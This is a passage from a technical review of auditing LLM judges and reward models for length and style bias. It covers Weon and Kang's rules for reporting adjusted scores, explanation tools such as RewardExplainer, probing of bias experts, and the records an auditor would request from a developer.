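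A judge can be biased even when a regression shows only a weak linear dependence. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports how susceptible judges are to 12 biases, tested by changing the text they judge. For length, the rate was 66.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41.2 for Qwen3-8B, 30.5 for o4-mini and 11.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results don't conflict with Weon and Kang's, which came from different models and tests, but they suggest that an auditor should measure bias by changing answers as well as by fitting a regression.

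### Weon and Kang's reporting rules

Weon and Kang propose a procedure for deciding what an auditor may say about an adjusted score:

1. If there are pairs that differ in style but not in quality, report the effect of style before and after the correction, and the change in the lead of good answers over bad ones. The remaining steps are then unnecessary.
2. Otherwise, check whether surface features alone predict the quality labels with an AUC of at least 0.65. If they don't, report that there is no usable subset.
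3. Check that surface features predict at least 5% of the variation in the score, and that the score's AUC is at least 0.03 lower on the subset than overall. If either condition fails, refuse to adjust the score.
4. Subtract the predicted part, and report whether the correlation with the surface index is now 0.05 or less.
5. Report a gain on the subset only if its 95% interval lies above zero, and always give the change on all answers beside it.

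The quality labels must come from a source that had no access to the score. The adjusted score is for use in the audit and doesn't replace the raw score. That makes these rules stricter than the usual practice of training a policy on the adjusted reward.

The procedure rejected six of the 12 cases in the main analysis at step 2 or 3. When the researchers completed the analysis anyway for seven other rejected datasets, three showed a gain on the subset, including one dataset of human preferences. They chose the thresholds by judgment and recommend measuring them again in a new field.

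More seriously, the procedure can't detect when style and quality are correlated. It did leave the judges unadjusted in the changed sample of programs, but for other reasons, and in simulations an equally harmful correction passed every check made before the adjustment. An auditor who knows from other evidence that style and quality are correlated should reject the correction even if it meets the thresholds.

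The rules could also apply to joint training, using the uncorrected twin's score as the score before correction. Without a twin, an auditor can report how strongly the main expert depends on style, but not how much joint training changed that dependence or how much it reduced quality.

### Can explanation tools make up the difference?

Tools that explain a reward model by editing answers and rescoring them need no access to its training, so they should also work on a main expert. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. A typical explanation is that the reward model favours answers that restate details from the user's question. To test an explanation, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower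 score rises and the higher one falls.

Between 38% and 48% of the trained tool's explanations passed, depending on the reward model and the language model used to explain it. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed. More than half of the explanations failed at least one of the two changes. A rewrite can also alter more than the intended behaviour. An auditor can use the tool to find possible biases but should confirm each one with controlled pairs.

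The tool can suggest biases that nobody had listed. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, it suggested padding, formal wording and precise statements of uncertainty, among others. Training the model further on examples with these features raised its average score on a test of resistance to exploitation from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the tool's suggestions.

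All three reward models in the study were public models without a bias expert. The method should still reveal what a jointly trained main expert rewards. An auditor would also have to run it on an otherwise identical model trained without the bias expert to find out what joint training removed.

An auditor who finds length information in a main expert's hidden states hasn't shown that length affects its score. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* describes a simple classifier trained to detect word overlap, a known shortcut, from a model's internal representation. Compression measures how compactly the classifier can encode the overlap labels, and higher compression means the information is easier to extract. For a product of experts trained jointly, compression rose from 3.2 to 4.0, while accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails rose from 39%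 to 65%. The model relied on the shortcut less, although word overlap was easier to extract from its representation.

Subtraction can also leave traces that a correlation doesn't detect, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence that a correction is complete. On SNLI, an inference dataset, Weon and Kang's correction removed the linear link between the score and the surface predictor's decisions. But a more flexible classifier could recover those decisions better from the adjusted score (AUC 0.827) than from the raw one (AUC 0.581).

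If the bias expert is saved, an auditor could also check after training whether it and the main expert respond to the same parts of an answer. *Guide the Learner* (2023) makes a similar comparison during training, extending the product of experts by comparing how much the main model and the biased model each rely on individual words. Overlap would not prove a fault, since the same words can matter for both quality and bias.

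Other tools search the preference data itself. This is useful for joint training because the bias expert may have learned any regularity in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict which answer won. The strongest predictor on the safety questions in RewardBench2 was an apologetic refusal. In another part of the benchmark it was length, and none of 95 candidate features was significant on questions that test precise instructions. Such a list helps an auditor decide which features to vary, but doesn't show which ones a particular reward model uses.

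### Records to ask for

An auditor should ask for different records under each approach.

| Purpose | Fitted curve | Bias expert |
|---|---|---|
| See the correction | Raw score, correction and adjusted score for every audit answer | Scores from the main expert, the saved bias expert and an uncorrected twin for every audit answer |
| Reproduce it | Calibration answers with their prompts, features, fitting code and correction strength | Preference pairs, starting models, loss functions, learning rates, noise settings and random seeds |
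| Undo it | The original reward model and the fitted curve | The uncorrected twin's weights |
| Check its stability | Results of refitting on other answers, with answers to the same prompt kept together | Results of several training runs, with and without the bias expert |
| Follow later changes | Each refitted curve, its date and the answers used | Each retrained pair of experts and any new preference labels |

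Under both approaches, the developer should also supply pairs of answers that differ in length or style but not in quality, with evidence that their quality is equal. Some pairs should use styles that were not used to fit or train the correction. The developer should report results for all answers as well as any chosen subset, including the correlation between length and reward within prompts. It should also list every correction strength or training setting it tried, because the best of many results will look better than a typical one.

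If a policy will train on the reward, the auditor also needs samples from policies trained with and without the correction, because scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction will improve the policy. Human ratings or other independent quality measures of those samples matter more than either reward model's scores. For joint training, the policy trained without the correction should get its reward from the uncorrected twin, so the developer needs to plan for the twin before training begins.
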